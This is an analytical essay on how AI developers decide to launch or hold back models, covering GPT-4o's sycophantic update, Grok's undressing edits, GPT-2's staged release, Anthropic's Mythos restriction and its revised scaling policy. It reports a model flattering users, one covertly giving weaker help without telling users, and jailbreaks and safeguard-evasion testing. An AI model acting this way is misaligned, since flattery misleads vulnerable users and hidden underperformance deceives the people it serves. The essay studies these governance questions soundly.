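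Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present it as a warning about dangerous models. She said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She also wanted him to remain chief executive, and criticised the board for firing him through a process nobody could trust. Her evidence is more credible because she was not using it in court to argue for his removal. Her focus on management also limits what the evidence can prove. An executive who tells colleagues different things may do so about budgets and promotions as well as safety, so a skipped review might be a symptom of disorder rather than a wish to avoid scrutiny. But whatever the motive, a safety board can't do its job if an executive's inaccurate remark is enough to let a model bypass it.

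The Indian test fits the momentum explanation reasonably well. Microsoft had a product to develop, and the review depended on someone at one of two companies stopping to request it. The testimony barely covers whether anyone weighed the value of an early test against its dangers. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute counts against a crude version of the identity explanation, which predicts that people who build products will push for release. Murati ran the technical side of the company, yet she insisted on a review. She also showed that one person with authority can interrupt a launch's momentum by checking a claim with a colleague.

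### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was reviewing updates to ChatGPT much more systematically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts and A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. In April, these methods gave conflicting results for an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B tests liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

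They had noticed sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. People often reward agreement, so the ratings probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. But its release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

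OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of how clear the warning was. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test report. In that case, the people who decided to release the model would have received a vaguer warning than the one their colleagues were discussing.

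OpenAI launched the update anyway, because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. A week later, the company called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

A vague objection lost for understandable reasons. According to a commentary in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, odd models are common, it is hard to identify what is wrong with them, and relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 40% of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight flawed ones and 36 sound ones. Only 18% of their objections would be right, so a manager who had seen many false alarms might reasonably expect another.

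The warning could still justify waiting. Suppose launching a flawed update does 10 units of harm, and a two-week delay that would reveal the flaw does 1. Launching despite an objection then has an expected harm of 1.8 units, so the company should wait. Without an objection, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4%, and the company should launch. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on subjective flags. It could also have held the update long enough to write a test for the testers' concerns. Its later plans included something similar, an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

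OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. But the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

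The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. The April update was available for less than a week, so it cannot account for months of such conversations. The decision to return to the March version may have mattered more than the more publicized April launch.

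OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, flattered users less and was better at recognising distress. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

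Private calculation fits this case best, although it may have worked indirectly. Four employees said that people who tried the April update were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which was an important measure for the business. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. The measure is dangerous because both can be true. Flattery brings people back, so its harm counted as a benefit, and a manager could sincerely choose the version that seemed to benefit users most and also made the most commercial sense.

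The quick withdrawal is evidence against a strong form of the momentum explanation, that a company cannot reverse a launch. It also suggests that OpenAI's leaders meant what they had said about benefiting users, at least once the evidence was obvious. But public ridicule also gave the company a commercial reason to act, and the less noticeable problem with the March version lasted much longer.

### Grok's image-editing tool, winter 2025–26

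Much less evidence is available about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Users soon asked it to undress the people in them. Grok often did, producing sexualised images of adults who had not consented and some of children.

xAI had reason to expect misuse. Its rules for users already banned pornographic images of real people, so someone there had thought of the danger. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool would make topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. These facts don't show what xAI's testers found before the December launch or whether anyone objected. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI, so it did not require xAI to hand over the messages and memos that would answer those questions.

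X presented the tool as a convenient way to edit pictures. After the abuse became public, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which placed responsibility on users. In January 2026, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. It then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Governments in several countries opened investigations or blocked the chatbot.

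The marginal-risk argument would have been a weak defense of xAI's launch. Websites that remove clothes from photographs already existed, but a person had to find one and upload a picture, whereas Grok could edit the picture in a public reply beneath the victim's own post. A rival was almost certain to offer the same editing ability, but much less likely to offer it in front of so many people.

The known facts fit a wish to attract users, a culture that dislikes restrictions, and simple haste, and no public evidence from the trial shows which of these mattered. But the facts cast doubt on the idea that seeing oneself as a guardian of AI safety makes a developer careful. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself on the witness stand as a leading advocate of safety and argued that AI should be kept away from people trying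 to make money from it. In an earlier deposition, he had contrasted Grok's record with ChatGPT's, citing lawsuits over self-harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety*. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's own lawyers, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. A leader who worries mainly about human extinction may pay little attention to a tool that humiliates people, or may trust his own company because he thinks it is the responsible one.

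### The warnings nobody hears about

Outsiders know about these launches because something went wrong or someone sued. The Indian test did no known damage, and few people would have heard of it if the board had not fired Altman. Three of the four cases involve OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors. Its directors fell out publicly with its chief executive, and a rival's lawyers then spent two years collecting its documents. A company with loyal directors and staff could have skipped more reviews without outsiders finding out.

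Cases like these also cannot show how often companies listen to warnings. Suppose staff at each of two companies object to 40 launches. Managers at the first company stop or change 30 of them, and three of the other ten fail publicly. Staff at the second company object more readily to small problems, so although managers stop or change only ten launches, just three of the other 30 fail publicly. Journalists would find three ignored warnings at each company, even though the first acted on 75% of objections and the second only 25%.

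Warnings that were heeded do sometimes become public by accident. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, worried that people were growing attached to Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create artificial friends. She tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. Some colleagues argued that adults should be free to use the app as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish that Krueger's concerns caused the split, but the company moved in the direction she wanted. The story became public five years later, only as background in an article about ChatGPT's failures. By then, OpenAI was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults.

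Counting models that developers openly held back corrects some of this bias, but companies choose which of those decisions to publicise. A fairer sample would include every launch a company considered, even those it cancelled, and record all objections before anyone knew the outcome. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Notes from its testers on all five would show whether managers usually listened to them and whether the testers' unease in April 2025 was unusual.

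## What happened when a developer held a model back?

OpenAI finished GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and each company refused to let customers have its powerful new model. Momentum alone therefore doesn't explain why companies release models. OpenAI later published the full model and Anthropic sold a successor, so the two cases are also evidence about what ends a period of restraint.

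### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It published intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

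OpenAI used the nine months to look for harm. In November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But it also said that readers found the full model's text slightly more credible than the previous version's, and that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

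By then, the delay was achieving less because two recent graduates had published their own version of the full model in August and other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models but kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give others a complete example of a staged release. A published plan can therefore prolong a delay as well as keep a launch on track.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

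Anthropic was worried enough about the abilities of an early version of Mythos Preview to spend 24 hours checking its alignment before staff began using it on February 24, 2026. The company had never done this before. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that outsiders learned of the model in March through a data leak.

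On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. It gave access, for cybersecurity only, to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it wanted to give defenders a head start before less careful developers had similar models. It had no plans to sell Preview more widely, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class with better safeguards, which it would first try on a less dangerous Opus model.

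Anthropic's decision to hold the model back is unusually good evidence about motives because the company's own rules did not require it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which it had rewritten in February, the company had judged catastrophic risk to be low. It thought the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. The lack of a requirement also meant that no rule specified when the restriction should end.

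The restriction was also less of a sacrifice than it looks. Customers had never had the model, so nobody lost a product they depended on. Anthropic's own staff kept using it, and estimated in a company survey that it made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of its overall research, but even a smaller gain is valuable when competitors cannot use the same tool to build AI. Google and Microsoft had access to the model, but not for that purpose.

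### What had changed by June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its partners on June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement. The model behind both was no less dangerous than Preview. Anthropic found it modestly better at hacking and was less confident than before that it was below the threshold for novel biological weapons.

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The evidence for that confidence included Anthropic's report that its classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, although those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. The company had also added cybersecurity safeguards to its Opus models first, as it had said it would in April.

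The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Testers had been attacking those safeguards for weeks, so Anthropic probably did not develop them in those seven days.

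One possible explanation is that the June 2 post described safeguards that were both strong and precise, whereas Fable's were strong but blocked some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted in order to launch sooner. But the launch included customer trials and a system card of more than 300 pages, so Anthropic must already have been far along in preparing it by June 2. The company was publicly describing an essential condition as unmet while preparing to launch within days, as the momentum explanation would predict.

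Defenders had not finished using their head start to patch flaws. Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws and that they had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, but it launched Fable 18 days after the update. Attackers with an unrestricted model could move much faster than the maintainers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows.

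Launching before the flaws were fixed could still make sense if the classifiers worked well enough. Suppose a release without classifiers would do 1,000 units of harm in June but only 500 in September, after more repairs, and the delay would forgo benefits worth 20 units. If the classifiers prevent 99% of the harm, waiting reduces it from 10 units to 5, which is too little to justify the delay. If they prevent only 90%, waiting reduces it from 100 units to 50, so the delay is worthwhile. Anthropic did not publish such an estimate.

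On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder suggested in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have comparable hacking skills. Even so, Anthropic was not falling behind commercially. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the next-best model after Fable on a leading index of general ability was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Competition may explain why Anthropic wanted to release Fable eventually, but it is a weak explanation for choosing June over July.

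In the spring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed wider access to Preview because Anthropic lacked computing power. A spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the dispute was about access for more companies, and serving the general public takes far more capacity. Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Fable cost 60% less. If the prices reflect running costs, Anthropic might have struggled to offer Preview to everyone in April even if it had wanted to. When it launched Fable, it was still unsure whether it could serve all its subscribers.

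Just over a week before the launch, Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Fable cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, so a successful launch could have helped to attract investors. But a company about to sell shares also has a financial reason for caution, because a disaster involving its newest product would hurt it badly. Better safeguards, a cheaper model and the approaching share sale all made a June launch more attractive, but Anthropic gave only the safeguards as its reason.

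### Hidden limits on AI research

One safeguard shows how much Anthropic wanted to launch quickly. The original system card, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, described limits on requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable would give these users less effective help without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

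Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism even from safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model to do the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

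Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the limits visible. Fable now passes these requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, as it does with requests about hacking. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so engineers need time to make it robust, whereas a hidden one allowed the company "to ship quickly with very few false positives".

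Anthropic therefore chose secrecy partly to avoid a delay. It responded to the safety concern by changing the product's safeguards rather than its launch date, as the momentum explanation would lead us to expect. Critics then led Anthropic to change the safeguard again, but it kept the restriction.

### When the government imposes the delay

Not all the restraint in 2026 was voluntary. That spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on June 2, after working with its partners and the government for several weeks. So for part of the nine weeks, Anthropic wanted to share the model more widely than officials did.

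Three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut down both models for every customer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them too. Stratechery reported that the warning apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Access resumed on July 1, after 19 days.

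OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although an executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Delays that a government orders or requests are weaker evidence about a developer's motives than voluntary ones. A company that cares only about profit and one that cares mainly about safety would both obey a legal order. OpenAI received a request, which it could in principle have refused, but any AI company has commercial reasons to cooperate with a government that can restrict its exports. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI would have limited the launch of GPT-5.6 without the request or sold the model to everyone.

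A company's response to an imposed delay can be more revealing. Anthropic supported giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but said this order lacked a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic presented that outcome as a reason to reject the standard, without discussing whether a halt might be justified. This fits a professional identity in which releasing models is normal, but it also fits a company that has just lost its newest source of revenue, or one that sincerely believes officials have misunderstood a minor problem.

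### Calculation, marketing or identity?

Anthropic's voluntary restraint has at least three plausible explanations, each leading to different expectations. The company may have calculated that waiting was better for the world, used the danger to advertise its model, or acted on its staff's image of themselves as the careful developers.

| Question | Calculation | Marketing | Safety-minded identity |
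|---|---|---|---|
| Do outside tests confirm the danger? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily, if staff believe in it |
| What ends the restriction? | Safeguards that meet a standard set in advance | A good moment for publicity or sales | A way to release that staff consider careful |
| How does the company treat its own use? | By the same standard as other people's | With few limits | As safer than other people's |

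*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced GPT-2, but it needed money. It set up a profit-seeking arm the following month and secured $1 billion from Microsoft that July. The article argues that Anthropic, too, had little to lose from creating excitement while it prepared a commercial launch, as long as its model stayed ahead of competitors'.

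Outsiders' findings rule out the claim that the danger Anthropic described was only hype. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software and rated as serious, with six independent security firms doing most of the work. The reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

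The marketing explanation may still be partly right, because a company can advertise a real danger. Anthropic promised its Project Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free usage and announced the price they would pay afterwards in the same post, so the project was a way to win customers as well as protect software. But publicity alone does not explain why Anthropic accepted safeguards that annoyed paying customers in June. A company interested only in attention could have issued the same warnings and sold Fable with lighter filters. It might also have welcomed a government order that treated its product as a threat to national security, whereas Anthropic played down the abilities that had apparently alarmed officials. This is weaker evidence, because the order also stopped Anthropic from selling the model.

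The cost-benefit explanation fits the conditions Anthropic announced in April and its decision to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. It also fits Anthropic's later releases. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. If the restrictions had been only a publicity campaign, Anthropic could have dropped them once people were familiar with the model.

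By November, Anthropic was mostly restricting abilities rather than whole models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% on one hacking test when its safeguards were removed. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in September, scored 61.7%. Ordinary customers were therefore using a model with greater underlying hacking ability than the restricted one. This arrangement depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so a careful cost-benefit calculation would need a clear standard for judging them.

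Anthropic never published such a standard in a form outsiders could check. In April, it said only that safeguards must detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It launched Fable although the UK's testers had made progress towards a general jailbreak. Anthropic argued that perfect protection was probably impossible and that it needed only to make such attacks slow, costly and easy to detect. That is a reasonable aim, but the company did not say how slow or costly attacks had to be. If it had named a figure in April and delayed the launch because testers broke through faster or at lower cost, the case that it was acting on calculation would be much stronger.

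Self-interest could also explain why Anthropic held Preview back. The research advantage, the high cost of running Preview and the lack of a stronger competitor all reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by waiting. A company interested only in profit would probably have released Preview earlier if a rival had been taking its customers, or if the model had been cheap to run. Neither condition clearly applied, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held the model back under real commercial pressure.

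The hidden limits on AI research are the best evidence that a safety-minded identity played a role. When Anthropic restricted hacking, it had good reason to exempt its own staff, because its engineers are much less likely to attack a hospital than an anonymous customer is. That reasoning is weaker for AI research, because Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up the whole field, and its own use of the model could do that at least as much as a competitor's. Exempting its staff from these limits makes sense only if Anthropic is a safer developer than the others. It may be, but its staff would also like to believe that it is.

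Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that only they take the dangers seriously enough, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that are good for business. Its other example is Anthropic's decision to keep business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks and would not use it for training, but Stratechery suspects the company will eventually find a safety reason to train on it.

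An identity built on caution also helps explain why Anthropic went beyond its written rules in April. Anthropic's staff see themselves as people who build powerful AI carefully, so releasing a model with strict safeguards may fit that identity better than withholding it indefinitely. They would face a harder choice if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. Marginal-risk reasoning might then favour an immediate launch, while people who valued their own caution might still refuse. No competitor is known to have done this during the nine weeks, so the episode doesn't show which consideration would have prevailed.

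## Do developers keep the rules they set for themselves in advance?

When developers write a rule two years before a release, they don't yet know what they would lose by delaying or what their rivals will be selling, as they do on launch day. The rule therefore records what they thought at the time would justify stopping. If the company later keeps the rule even when doing so hurts its business, its stated reasoning probably does influence its decisions. If it rewrites the rule just as the rule begins to restrict it, something else may be driving the decision, although the company may also have learned that the rule was a bad one.

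As with employees' statements, keeping a rule is informative only if it requires a sacrifice. Suppose a company that means its rules keeps one that requires a sacrifice 90% of the time, and a company that writes them for show does so 30% of the time. An observer who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind should be 75% confident that it is sincere after seeing it keep such a rule, and 12.5% confident after seeing it break one.

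### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No other company had a safety framework of this kind, and 11 have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The policy matched each capability threshold to a package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

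The promise always had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its rules because of what others did. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it also covered cases where another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

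Anthropic also relaxed some smaller rules, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists them with the company's reasons. In 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

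The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It said it would adopt some safeguards regardless of what other companies did. It recommended stronger ones for the whole industry, including security that could stop hackers working for a government, but would not promise to adopt them alone. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

The company replaced the pause with a promise to publish more. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*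 gives October 6 as the date the company met this goal, almost three months early. This is some evidence that the company pursues its voluntary goals, but meeting a goal that conflicted with a launch would be stronger evidence, because better testing also makes it easier to launch a model.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. But it had that freedom before it wrote any policy, and the original promise was valuable because it limited the company's freedom to continue.

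### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. He began his case with security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its most capable future models from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

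In announcing the change, Anthropic supported this point with a report in which RAND, a research institute, found its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". The report supports the point only partly, because the standard Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, the level below.

Karnofsky then argued that Anthropic should not pause alone, because its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the best models. He thought a lone pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he doubted it would. Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared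 that if the company stopped work on such ambiguous evidence, people would think it was crying wolf.

His third argument was about honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could halt the company, the staff who assess the model have a strong reason to read ambiguous evidence as showing that it hasn't. Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the problem by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

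Karnofsky's first two arguments support dropping the pause if he was right about how other companies and governments would react. The third is weaker, because Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company says no well-established organisations yet exist to review its risk assessments, which explains why it kept that decision for itself, but it is still judging its own models.

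Karnofsky also wrote that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws, that he had been pushing for it for about a year, and that high risk from current models had not prompted it. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic changed the rule to release a particular model. But he expected the old rule to become very burdensome within two years, so the company removed it with that burden in mind. The new policy also took effect the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then. A complete rewrite takes months, so tests of that model probably did not prompt it, but the leaders must have known that a much stronger model was coming.

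### A promise that staff had called binding

Critics answered that Anthropic had broken its word. People compared the old policy to the ropes of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in this way and that he should hold them to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

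Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also pointed out that in earlier writing he had discussed escape clauses and relied on governments to turn company policies into law.

A more basic objection is that a company cannot bind itself with a rule it is free to rewrite. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea. If so, the old policy recorded what they believed in 2023 but did little to constrain what they did in 2026. One critic complained that hardly anyone mentioned the money at stake. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want independent people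 to check it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. To use the escape clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even if it was adding a lot. They valued the new reports, particularly those on models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return.

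They also noticed that the company had changed its starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies lead to the same result when Anthropic knows what its competitors are doing. When it doesn't know, it can now go ahead, whereas before it had to keep the stronger safeguards. This moves the burden of proof to the people who want to stop, as happened at Morton Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch.

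### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the first 29 months and five more between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

Other changes redefined the thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it significantly helped a capable team to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. On May 26, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic changed the definition. The model now had to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which was harder to meet, but the weapon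 only had to be about as destructive as COVID-19, which was easier. Anthropic then found that Fable 5 fell short of the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have crossed the old one. The momentum explanation predicts this timing, but Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that a revision could easily have come shortly before a launch by chance.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if AI doubles the normal rate of progress. For example, if developers normally improve the combined effect of computing power and better methods ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means improving it 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. In July, the company clarified that the overall rate must rise. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to its previous rate, the threshold would not be met, even though AI accounted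 for half the progress. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the clarification also makes the threshold harder to reach.

On November 9, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model alone did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold anyway, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

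The announcement supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Once crossing the threshold no longer threatened to stop the company, Anthropic declared it crossed ahead of time, based on a forecast. But the declaration appeared in a document for people buying its shares, who could sue if the company concealed an important risk, so the law may partly explain its openness.

The announcement also shows what difference removing the pause made. The old policy had a similar threshold for AI research, and reaching it would have required security that Karnofsky thought the company could not build in time. If the policy had not changed, Anthropic would probably have had to choose within nine months between pausing, invoking the escape clause and breaking its promise.

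Anthropic's current policy commits it to a delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one can already make that argument, it must wait until its own precautions are as good. The policy does not commit it to wait if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom be sure of a long lead.

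Yet the company did slow down that month. It delayed its next training run and adopted an experimental rule that staff must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Neither step appears in the policy, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2. The policy did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview either. Anthropic's most visible acts of restraint in 2026 therefore depended on its leaders' judgment at the time, and they can reverse those decisions as easily as they made them.

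### When a rival releases first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow exceptions to their own rules when competitors are careless. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company | If a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone | If this reasoning plays a major role, it must publish an analysis of competitors and benefits, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |
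| OpenAI | It may lower the safeguards it requires | It must confirm what the rival did, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No comparable list |

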